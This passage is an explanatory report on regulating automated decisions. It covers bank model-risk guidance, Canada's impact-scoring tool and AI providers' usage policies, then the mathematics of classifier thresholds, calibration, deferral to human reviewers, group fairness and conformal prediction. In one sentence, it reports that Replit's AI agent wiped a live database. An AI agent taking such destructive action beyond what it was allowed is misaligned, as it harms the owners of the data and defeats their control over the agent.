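Legislators narrowed the bill through amendments. Earlier versions protected "workers" and covered "deactivation" by platforms such as Uber, and one version let workers sue. The final text protects employees and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of US$500 per violation. It therefore does little for drivers whom California treats as independent contractors. The penalty also costs a large employer much less than a careful review, unless there are many violations or the commissioner orders reinstatement.

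### How US bank regulators grade models

The main US bank regulators do not list uses or measure influence on individual decisions. They expect a bank to grade each of its models and to spend more effort on those that matter most. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April together with two other regulators, mainly for banks with more than US$30 billion in assets. It describes three factors:

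- *Inherent risk* comes from the model itself. It rises with complexity, with the number of critical assumptions and with poor or limited data.
- *Exposure* is how much the output matters to the bank's business, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio.
- *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help it meet regulations or manage financial risk generally rate higher.

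A model's exposure and purpose together determine its *materiality*. A complicated model that predicts how busy a bank's branches will be has more inherent risk than a simple one that sets reserves for US$40 billion of mortgages, but the simple model is far more material and needs closer testing. If a bank finds a model immaterial, it may do little more than keep it on a list, watch its performance and check whether its materiality changes.

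The guidance addresses harm to the bank, defining model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A credit model that wrongly refused 500 people in one town could therefore count as a minor risk, even if the harm to those people was serious. Applicants have to rely on lending and discrimination laws for protection.

SR 26-2 excludes some of the simplest and most advanced automated systems. Its definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks should still use their own risk management and governance to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Regulators can also still act against unsafe practices.

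One objection is that this exclusion leaves banks without specific advice where they need it most. They have decades of experience validating credit scores but very little validating language models that read loan applications. The exclusion also creates an odd incentive, because a bank can move the same decision about the same customers outside the guidance by replacing a statistical credit model with a language model that answers "approve" or "refuse".

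The regulators had reasonable grounds for holding back advice on testing generative models, but they could still have applied the exposure and purpose factors to every system. SR 26-2 relies heavily on comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, which works for predicted loan defaults and is much harder for a generated letter. Detailed instructions written in April 2026 might also have been out of date within a year, and banks tend to follow even voluntary guidance closely. Unlike inherent risk, which depends on how a model works, exposure and purpose depend on what the bank does with it, so a bank can rate a language model on those two factors as easily as any other model.

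Bank regulators have acknowledged that they have more work to do on AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced a plan to request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Any resulting guidance would come only after the OCC had collected comments.

### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government requires departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before launching an automated decision system. The result places the system at one of four levels, from little impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV), and the level determines which safeguards the government's directive on automated decisions requires. According to the government's guide, the directive covers systems that only assist an officer as well as those that decide alone.

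The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, assigns each system to one of four levels. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, for a raw score of up to 169, and 41 questions about mitigation, for a score of up to 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. A result of up to 25% of the maximum raw score is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

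Take a system with a raw score of 95. One mitigation point can decide whether the law requires a person to make the decision:

| | Mitigation score 61 | Mitigation score 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 available points | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction from the raw score | none | 95 × 0.15 = 14.25 |
| Final score | 95 | 80.75 |
| Share of the 169 available points | 56% | 48% |
| Level | III | II |
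| Who makes the final decision | a person | software may decide alone |

The last row follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. At Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, while at Levels I and II the system can decide without direct human involvement. The drop to Level II also meant that the department's most senior official no longer had to approve the system. The directive was amended on 24 June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The 2026 scoring guide still links the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

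The deduction can be defended because it gives departments a reason to consult people, check their data, keep audit trails and offer a way to challenge decisions. Its effect is also modest, since only systems with raw scores from about 86 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II. And if human decision-makers would accept nearly every result, as clerks did in Poland's job centres, good data and a working appeal might protect people better than human review would.

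The deduction wrongly treats a safeguard as if it lowered the stakes. Better data may make a wrongful refusal of disability benefit less likely, but each wrongful refusal does just as much damage. Departments also earn mitigation points for measures that hardly affect errors, such as consultations, which are worth 10 of the 77 points, and privacy protections. A department can therefore qualify to remove human decision-makers without showing that its system makes fewer mistakes than they do. It would be more sensible to base the requirement for human decision-makers on the raw score, and to waive it only for a department that has measured its system's errors and found them acceptably rare.

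The raw score has a similar weakness, because it adds together the stakes of the decision and the features of the system. Questions about impact are worth at most 52 points, and the question about the type of decision at most 8. A system with the maximum on both would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. It would need another 26 points, for features such as an opaque algorithm or sensitive data, before the directive required a person to decide. Real benefit systems use personal data, so they would score some of those points. But a simple, transparent system scores lower than an opaque one with the same stakes, and Robodebt's formula was simple and easy to explain.

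The guide also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unproven safeguard gets no credit, but for risk questions, not knowing the answer lowers the score. Departments have to complete the questionnaire again before launch, which should replace many of the guesses. Still, scoring unknown risks at the maximum would give departments a stronger reason to find the answers.

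### What AI companies require of their customers

Companies that sell access to generative models set their own conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include employment, credit, housing, insurance, medicine, migration and law enforcement, a list similar to the one in Annex III of the EU AI Act.

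Under Anthropic's September 2025 policy, a qualified professional must check a model's advice or decision in fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing before it reaches a consumer or becomes final. Anthropic's customer must also disclose that it used AI. These requirements apply to consumer services, not to dealings between businesses.

Google's December 2024 policy bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights, in fields such as employment, health care and social welfare, unless a human supervises them. Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services requires "appropriate human oversight" in any field if an application could injure someone or seriously affect their legal or financial position, job prospects or human rights.

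All four companies therefore rely on their customers to have a person oversee the system. "Human review" and "human supervision" could mean anything from spending an hour on one file to glancing at a list of 200 names. The provider usually sees the text going in and out of its model, but not what the customer's staff do with it. It can suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but a rejected job applicant has no contract with the provider and normally cannot enforce its policy.

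In Colorado, a provider's acceptable-use policy could help determine whether its chatbot is exempt from the state's new law. The law exempts a chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, provided that an acceptable-use policy prohibits using its content in them. On a literal reading, a policy that allows such use after human review would not qualify. Providers that want the exemption may have to offer products whose policies ban such use completely, and then show that they did not sell those products to recruiters or lenders.

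### Rules that follow the use or the technology

A single lender's software shows how far the tests diverge. The table assumes that every regime applied to the lender in full.

| System | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act, high-risk | Colorado | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed income limit that refuses applicants automatically | covered | not covered | covered | not covered |
| Machine-learning credit score that staff nearly always follow | covered | covered | covered | covered |
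| Language model that recommends refusal to an officer who studies each file | not covered | covered | covered | not covered |
| Language model that only summarises the file | not covered if the officer really decides | possibly exempt | exempt | not covered |

The best argument for rules based on how a system is used is that a decision can harm people whatever produced it. Losing a benefit is just as harmful when the software is a 20-line formula. Such rules would have covered Robodebt, which a law about AI would have missed. They also remain applicable as technology changes. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and needs no new wording to cover a language model that refuses loans. And a company cannot avoid such rules by switching to another kind of model.

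The best argument for basing rules on the technology is that safeguards have to fit the system. Measuring the false positive rate makes sense for a fraud classifier but almost no sense for a model that writes letters. An agent needs limits on what it can delete or spend, which would be pointless for a credit score. Rules based on use also miss harm that doesn't come from a decision about a person, such as refusing them a job or a loan. For example, neither Article 22 nor Colorado's law would have applied when Replit's agent wiped a live database. A general-purpose model also has no particular use when its developer releases it, so rules for the developer have to refer to the model itself.

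These arguments concern two different questions, whether a system needs safeguards and which ones it needs. The first should depend on what the system can do to people or property, and the rules based on use mostly get this right, provided that they cover an agent's actions as well as decisions about individuals. The second depends on how the system works. SR 26-2 mistakenly bases its coverage on the technology, so a language model that recommends refusing loans can fall outside it. The AI company policies identify high-stakes uses sensibly, but they mistakenly base the choice of safeguards on use too, prescribing human review for nearly all of these uses whether the model produces one yes-or-no answer a day or thousands of pages.

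## Decision thresholds and referral to a person in classifiers

An organisation can change a classifier's threshold or refer doubtful cases to a person without retraining the model, but both safeguards work only if the classifier's scores match the probabilities they appear to represent.

Suppose a bank uses logistic regression, a simple type of model, to detect card fraud. Software first turns each payment into *features*, the facts that the model uses. The model starts from a fixed number, here −5, and adds a weight for each feature it finds: 1.2 for a new device, 0.8 for a foreign shop and 0.9 for an amount more than five times the customer's average. A payment with all three has a total of −2.1. The formula 1 / (1 + e^2.1) converts that into a score of about 0.11, the model's estimate of the probability of fraud. The payment goes through if the threshold is 0.5, but if the threshold is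 0.1, the bank blocks the payment until the customer confirms it.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

Let p be the probability of fraud, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed fraud. Blocking the payment is a mistake only if it is honest, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is fraudulent, so the expected cost of that is p × c_FN. Blocking is at least as cheap when

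(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, which rearranges to p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

A fraud classifier's threshold for blocking a payment can be set by dividing the cost of a false alarm by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed fraud. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. Blocking a payment with a 0.11 probability of fraud then has an expected cost of 0.89 times the cost of a false alarm, compared with 0.99 times for letting it through. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors cost the same.

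Costs can also differ from case to case, so each case needs its own threshold. If a false alarm costs the bank €5 and a missed fraud costs it the amount of the payment, the threshold is 0.2 for a €20 payment and 0.0025 for a €2,000 one.

Whoever applies the formula has to decide whose losses to count. A benefits agency might judge a missed overpayment to be nine times as bad as wasting an investigator's time on a false alarm, and set the threshold at 0.1. But if a flag stops an honest claimant's rent money, and the agency considers that as bad as a missed overpayment, the threshold should be 0.5. An agency that leaves out the claimant's losses will flag too many people, however good its model is.

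### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule needs real probabilities, but many models don't produce them. One common reason is that developers train the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments because fraud is rare. The model then gives scores that would be right if half of all payments were fraudulent. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives a correction for when both kinds of error are equally costly. If training had r frauds per honest payment and real use has r′, the threshold should be r / (r + r′). With equal numbers in training and 1% fraud in use, the threshold is 0.99. If a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false alarm, it is about 0.92. A bank that kept it at 0.1 would block payments with a chance of fraud as low as one in 900.

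To check calibration, an analyst groups past cases by score and compares each group's average score with the share that turned out positive. A *reliability diagram* plots one against the other, and a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here are 1,000 invented payments, with only three different scores to keep the sums short:

| Score | Payments | Share actually fraudulent | Gap |
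|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 700 | 3% | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 30% | 0.20 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases: 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.052.

With the threshold at 0.1, the bank blocks the 200 payments that scored 0.15, though only 6% of them are fraudulent. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed fraud costs 9, blocking these payments costs an average of 0.94 each, while letting them through would cost 9 × 0.06 = 0.54. The bank therefore loses 0.40 per payment, or 80 in total. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula for this loss. Whenever a miscalibrated score leads to the wrong decision, the expected loss is (c_FP + c_FN) × |true share − threshold|, where c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false alarm and a missed fraud. Here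 that is 10 × |0.06 − 0.10| = 0.40.

The bottom row of the table has the largest gap, but it causes no loss because 0.50 and 30% are both above the threshold. An error matters only if it moves a case across the threshold, which ECE does not measure. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes ECE as only a loose upper limit on what a decision-maker loses by trusting the scores. A useless model can also have a low ECE. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a program that gives every payment a score of 0.01 has an ECE of zero but cannot tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

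### Repairing miscalibrated scores

The standard fix is to keep the model unchanged and fit a function that converts its scores into better probabilities, using cases with known outcomes that were not used in training. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b. In its most natural form, it converts each score to log-odds, z, and then to the probability 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)), with a and b chosen to best fit the outcomes. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. If three equally large groups in rising order of score had fraud rates of 2%, 6% and 4%, it would merge the last two and give both a probability of 5%.

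Platt scaling can fit badly if the true relationship is not S-shaped, and isotonic regression can fit noise in a small sample. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. For two-label classifiers, Platt scaling on log-odds and two close relatives did best on average, and methods that fit smooth curves generally beat those that fit step functions, such as isotonic regression. But for older kinds of model on tabular data, no method consistently improved on the original scores. The gains were much larger for image classifiers.

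*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found a different ranking in data on telephone customer cancellations, with isotonic regression best for four of five models. Several of those models were trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which distorts the scores in a way that some smooth curves cannot correct. One dataset does not overturn the larger comparison, but this result is a good reason for an organisation to test a few methods on its own cases.

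Models also differ in how much their calibration needs correcting. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). They recommended *temperature scaling*, a version of Platt scaling with one adjustable number. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues later found that the newest image models were among the best calibrated (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021).

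Moving the threshold can work as well as recalibrating the scores. In the invented data, any threshold above 0.15 and up to 0.50 gives the right decision for all three groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that moving the threshold takes the same data as recalibrating, and that it works only if higher scores mean higher risk.

Neither repair can separate cases that share a score. The 200 payments with a 6% fraud rate might consist of 150 with a 1% risk and 50 with a 21% risk. The bank should block the 50, but any threshold on this score treats all 200 the same way. The bank would need a better model or a separate calibration for each kind of payment.

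### Referring uncertain cases

So far the system has had to decide every case. In 1957 C. K. Chow, working on machines that recognise written characters, analysed the option of refusing to decide. An error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of d. If the model's most likely label has probability q, deciding has an expected loss of 1 − q, so the system should decide only if 1 − q ≤ d, which means q ≥ 1 − d.

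*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the rule for d = 0.2, where a referral is penalized one fifth as much as an error. The system decides "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, decides "no" when it is below 0.2, and refers the remaining cases to a person. With two labels, the top probability is always at least 0.5, so the system should never refer if a referral is penalized more than half as much as an error.

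The same reasoning works when errors have different costs. In the fraud example, suppose a referral costs half as much as a false alarm. Letting a payment through is cheapest when the probability of fraud is below 0.5 / 9, or about 0.06, and blocking it is cheapest when the probability is above 0.5. Between those values, the bank should refer the payment to a person. The payment that scored 0.11 now goes to an analyst, at a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.89 for blocking it or 0.99 for letting it through.

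Two numbers describe how well referral works. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides itself, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. Raising the cut-off usually lowers both. For 1,000 invented cases:

| Lowest top probability at which the system decides | Referred | Coverage | Errors among decided cases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (decides everything) | 0 | 100% | 90 | 9.0% |
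| 0.70 | 80 | 92% | 58 | 6.3% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 80% | 32 | 4.0% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 60% | 12 | 2.0% |

Selective risk means little without coverage, because a system can reach a very low error rate by referring nearly everything.

In practice, the number of staff often determines the cut-off. If they can examine 200 of these cases, the organisation refers the 200 with the lowest top probability, which gives a cut-off of 0.85. The model would have got 58 of those wrong, or more than one in four. If staff could examine twice as many, the extra 200 would include only 20 errors, or one in ten. By Chow's rule, a cut-off of 0.85 is right if a referral is 0.15 times as bad as an error, so an organisation that considers errors worse than that relative to referrals should hire more reviewers.

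A fixed cut-off and a fixed budget have different effects when cases become harder. Suppose a new scam makes many more payments look doubtful. With a fixed cut-off, referrals increase and staff have to rush or fall behind. With a fixed budget, the workload stays the same, but the system decides cases that it would previously have referred. The organisation should watch the number of referrals if the cut-off is fixed, and the cut-off if the budget is fixed.

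### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every referral as equally useful. But people are better at some cases than others, and they aren't always good at the ones that are hard for the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

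They call their alternative *learning to defer*. The system learns from past cases where the person does better, and sends a case to the person when that person is likelier to be right. The results can be the opposite of Chow's, as in these two invented scans:

| | Chance the model is right | Chance the doctor is right | Chow's rule with d = 0.2 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 70% | 55% | refer | model decides |
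| Scan B | 90% | 97% | model decides | refer |

During training, the system adds up the model's losses on the cases it keeps and the person's losses on the cases it passes on, and tries to make the total as small as possible:

total loss = Σ [ (1 − s) × ℓ(y, model) + s × ℓ(y, person) ]

For each case, s is 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise, y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far a prediction is from y. An added penalty for each deferral can represent the person's time. If the person's loss were the same for every case, the formula would reduce to ordinary referral with a constant penalty.

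Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, counted plain errors instead:

expected errors = E[ 1(h ≠ y) × 1(r = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) × 1(r = 1) ]

Here h is the classifier's answer, m is the person's answer, r is 1 when the system defers to the person, and 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The best policy defers whenever the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the model's top label.

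Training adjusts a network in small steps that rarely change the number of errors, so it cannot minimise this formula directly. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the formula with a smooth one that treats "defer" as an extra label, so a network that sorts images into ten categories gets an eleventh output. Training raises the probability of the correct category and, if the person answered correctly, the probability of "defer" as well. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the smooth formula leads to the best policy.

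They tested the method on small photographs and simulated the person by drawing answers from those of real annotators. The person alone was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system 96.3%. The classifier decided 52% of the images and got 99.2% of those right. A simpler method, which estimated the model's and the person's reliability separately and then compared them, reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone. Learning to defer therefore helped here mostly by halving the person's work, and it raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

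The main practical difficulty is obtaining data, because the system requires the person's own answers on many cases with known outcomes. An organisation lacks these answers if it records only the final decision, after staff have seen the model's score. Madras and colleagues had to simulate their decision-makers with a second model because suitable records of real decisions were hard to obtain.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly dealt with complications of this kind. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025), cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), handles cases that the expert never labelled and controls how the work is divided. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, showed that adding experts can make the classifier itself worse, because the system also has to learn which expert to rely on. Their method selects one reliable expert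 for each training case. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses systems in which a few experts are the best choice for nearly every case.

Feedback after launch is also incomplete. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes that the system generally gets no data on how well the experts it did not consult would have done, so it may keep passing over someone who has improved. Experts' skill also changes over time as they tire or gain experience, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. These methods make learning to defer more realistic, but an organisation with a small team and few records will usually do better with Chow's rule and a check on how often its reviewers are right.

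### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons a case can be uncertain. It may be ambiguous, like a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Referral based on the model's score handles ambiguous cases fairly well but often misses unfamiliar ones, because a digit classifier shown a letter may still give one digit a probability of 0.99.

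*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this with models that classify satellite images. On ordinary images, leaving out the 10% of decisions with the lowest confidence made the rest more accurate. As the researchers degraded the images, this benefit shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models, leaving out those decisions made the rest less accurate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also found referral less effective on cancer images from a hospital that had not supplied the training data.

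Recalibration doesn't solve this problem. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every case by the same number, so with two labels the order of cases by confidence stays the same, and staff who can examine 200 cases get the same 200 as before. In the same 2025 experiments, temperature scaling greatly improved ECE but did not improve the choice of cases.

Training several models and combining their predictions did improve it, because their predictions may differ on a case that any one of them would get confidently wrong. This takes several times as much computing. Another option is a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, though it will also refer some cases that are unusual but easy. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) instead aims to keep selective risk below a chosen limit as conditions change, using a new batch of labelled cases after each change. The old cut-off remains in use until someone has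 labelled those cases.

### How referral can widen gaps between groups

Referral can make a system more accurate on average but less accurate for some of the people it affects. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. One task was to find fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

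Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the model referred more cases. The worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy before any referral, did much less well:

| Dataset | Examples | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as referrals rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photos | hair colour | gender | fell |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photos | water bird or land bird | background | rose at some points, fell at others |
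| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | fluid around the lungs | medical device | rose at some points, fell at others |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | toxicity | mention of Christianity | rose at some points, fell at others |
| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | whether one sentence follows from the other | negation words | rose slowly |

Even in MultiNLI, where referral improved accuracy for every group, it widened the gap between the two worst groups from 12 percentage points to 20. When the model referred half of all cases, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

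Referring uncertain cases to a person can lower a model's accuracy on the cases it keeps. In the CelebA dataset, blond men made up fewer than 1% of the training photos, and the model tended to label them as not blond. Suppose a model is right about 40 people in a group of 100 and refers the 50 cases it is least sure of. If it would have been right about half of those, it keeps 15 right answers and 35 wrong ones. Its accuracy in the group drops from 40% to 30% because a misleading clue, such as the link between gender and hair color, made it confident in its errors.

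These datasets were chosen because models were known to rely on such clues, so the results show that the problem can occur but don't measure how often. Other work suggests it also occurs on other datasets. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), methods that could refer cases made fewer errors, but methods that could not did best on five of six fairness measures.

Referring too many of a group's cases can also disadvantage that group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty concentrates in groups with little training data. Their members then wait longer for a decision, and any bias among reviewers affects them more often.

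A fair reviewer does not guarantee a fair system either. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier that flags offensive tweets. Its false positive rate was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, while the simulated reviewer had a gap of only 3 points. When they combined the two by comparing the classifier's confidence with the reviewer's, the gap rose to 44.9 points. An organisation therefore has to measure each group's error rates for the whole process, after referral.

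Several remedies exist, each with its own price:

- Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. Referral then improved accuracy for the worst groups as well. This requires knowing each person's group during training, and many organisations don't record race or are not allowed to.
- Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing classifier's output so that it meets chosen limits on both referrals and group differences. They need no known outcomes for this step, but they do need many cases, and the final accuracy still depends on the original model.
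- *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) refers predictions that appear unfair as well as those that are uncertain. That uses up part of the referral budget and relies on reviewers to correct the unfairness.
- *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) avoids penalising small groups by using evidence from the larger groups they belong to. This works less well if the small group really is different.

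Of these methods, training for the worst-off group is the most convincing where the data exist, because it reduces confident errors. The others mainly change who decides a case.

### Why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict

A single threshold can produce different error rates across groups even if the model ranks cases equally well in each. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared racial groups across 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, they found no statistically significant difference between groups in how well any model ranked patients. But at the shared threshold, the typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates was 12 per 100 healthy X-rays at one hospital and 6 at the other. They suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining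 a model. Their tests could have missed moderate differences in ranking, which may also contribute to the gap.

Recalibrating the scores for each group would not generally equalise the error rates. Suppose a model gives each person either a high or a low score, and both scores are accurate in both groups: 60% of people with a high score and 10% of those with a low score have a disease. The disease affects 40% of group A and 20% of group B, so more people in A have high scores. A clinic sends everyone with a high score for further tests.

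| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score: ill / healthy | 360 / 240 | 120 / 80 |
| Low score: ill / healthy | 40 / 360 | 80 / 720 |
| False positive rate | 240 / 600 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 40 / 400 = 10% | 80 / 200 = 40% |

A healthy person in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to undergo unnecessary tests, and an ill person in group B is four times as likely as one in group A to go undiagnosed. The model treats people with the same score alike, but the groups have different mixtures of high and low scores.

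Now suppose a different model has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups. In group A, it flags 320 ill and 120 healthy people, so 73% of its flags are right. In group B, it flags 160 ill and 160 healthy people, so 50% are right. Although the error rates are equal, a flagged person is more likely to be ill in group A because illness is more common there (the base-rate effect).

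No system can have both equal calibration and equal error rates across groups unless the groups' base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. Madras and colleagues credit this general result to Alexandra Chouldechova and to Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. More data or a different threshold cannot remove the conflict, though a more accurate model reduces it.

An organisation can set a separate threshold for each group to bring the groups' false positive rates together, but it then treats people from different groups differently even when their risk is the same. The law sometimes forbids this. US employers, for example, may not use different cut-off scores by race on employment tests.

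Which property matters more depends on what happens to the people flagged. A doctor who uses a score to discuss treatment with a patient needs a given score to mean the same thing for every patient, so calibration should come first. If a flag stops someone's benefit, honest claimants are most at risk, so the agency should give more weight to how often it wrongly flags them in each group.

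## Measuring uncertainty when the output is generated text

A bank can use a classifier's score to decide which payments to refer for review, but a text generator's token probabilities do not show how likely a letter it writes is to be true. Researchers have tried several ways to measure this likelihood. Conformal prediction has the firmest mathematical basis, but it predates today's text generators and suits classifiers best.

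### Prediction sets for a classifier

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a shop's classifier sorts customers' messages into 20 queues, and the shop accepts that the right queue will be missing from the set 10% of the time. It would proceed as follows:

1. Collect 999 past messages that played no part in training and whose right queue staff know.
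2. Give each message a calibration score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right queue. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. With n calibration cases and an error allowance of α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and here 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.
4. For a new message, compute the same score for all 20 queues and keep every queue that scores no higher than the cut-off.

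If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every queue with a probability of at least 0.15. A message that the model rates as 62% billing, 25% refunds and 8% deliveries gets the set {billing, refunds}. If the model rates a message as 97% billing, the set is just {billing}.

The argument for the method is short. If the new message comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its right queue is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls in the first 900 is therefore 90%, and ties can only raise it:

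P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises. A bad model also reaches 90%, but its sets are large. A model with random scores would need sets of about 18 of the 20 queues, which is too many to be useful.

### What the 90% does not promise

The guarantee is an average over all messages. If 90% of customers write in English and their sets contain the right queue 93% of the time, the figure for everyone else can be as low as 63%, because 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%. The shop could calibrate each language separately if it had enough messages in each. However, researchers have proved that no method can guarantee a useful 90% for each possible input without further assumptions about the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free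 Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reviews this result.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples the shop might have drawn. With 999 cases, the true coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%, but with 50 it could easily be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

A less obvious gap, which matters more for automation, is that the 10% allowance covers all the sets together, so sets with one label can be wrong more often than that. The natural policy is to let software act on those sets and refer the other cases to a person. Out of 1,000 messages, 600 might get a single queue, with 90 of those wrong, while the sets for the other 400 miss the right queue only 10 times. The 100 misses are within the allowance, but the messages that nobody checks have an error rate of 15%, which the shop has to measure itself.

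The guarantee also fails when the data change. If a product recall brings in complaints unlike any of the 999 messages, the old cut-off no longer has a known error rate.

### Why text needs a different method

Step 4 scores every possible output, which is easy with 20 queues but impossible with free text. Even if it were possible, the resulting set would not help much, because a set that contained one good answer would also contain millions of rewordings of it. "You have 30 days to appeal" and "Any appeal must reach us within 30 days" mean nearly the same thing, but the model splits its probability between them. A correct answer can therefore have a low score just because there are many ways to phrase it.

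Step 2 also fails, because it assumes that each case has one right label, and a letter can be partly right. One group of researchers avoided these problems by building sets from a handful of sampled answers, and another by applying the arithmetic to the separate claims within one answer.

### Sampling until a good answer turns up

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, have the model answer the same prompt repeatedly. Their method adds each answer to a set unless it nearly duplicates one already there or its quality score is too low, and stops once confidence in the whole set is high enough. It sets the cut-offs for similarity, quality and confidence using calibration prompts for which a checker can tell whether an answer is acceptable. The method guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of calibration prompts, at least the target share of new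 sets will contain an acceptable answer.

The tests covered trivia questions, summaries of news articles and reports on chest X-rays, with up to 20 samples per prompt. The criterion for an acceptable output differed by task. A trivia answer had to match the reference, and a summary had to share enough wording with one written by a person. Shared wording is a rough test, because a summary can use most of the same words as a good one and still reverse the key fact.

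The method cannot meet every target. If none of the 20 samples is acceptable for 15% of prompts, no choice of cut-offs can reach a 90% target. A set of outputs is also awkward for a decision-maker to use. A radiologist who receives five draft reports, at least one of them probably acceptable, still has to read the X-ray to find out which. Quach and colleagues partly address this by also identifying phrases and sentences that are each likely to be correct on their own.

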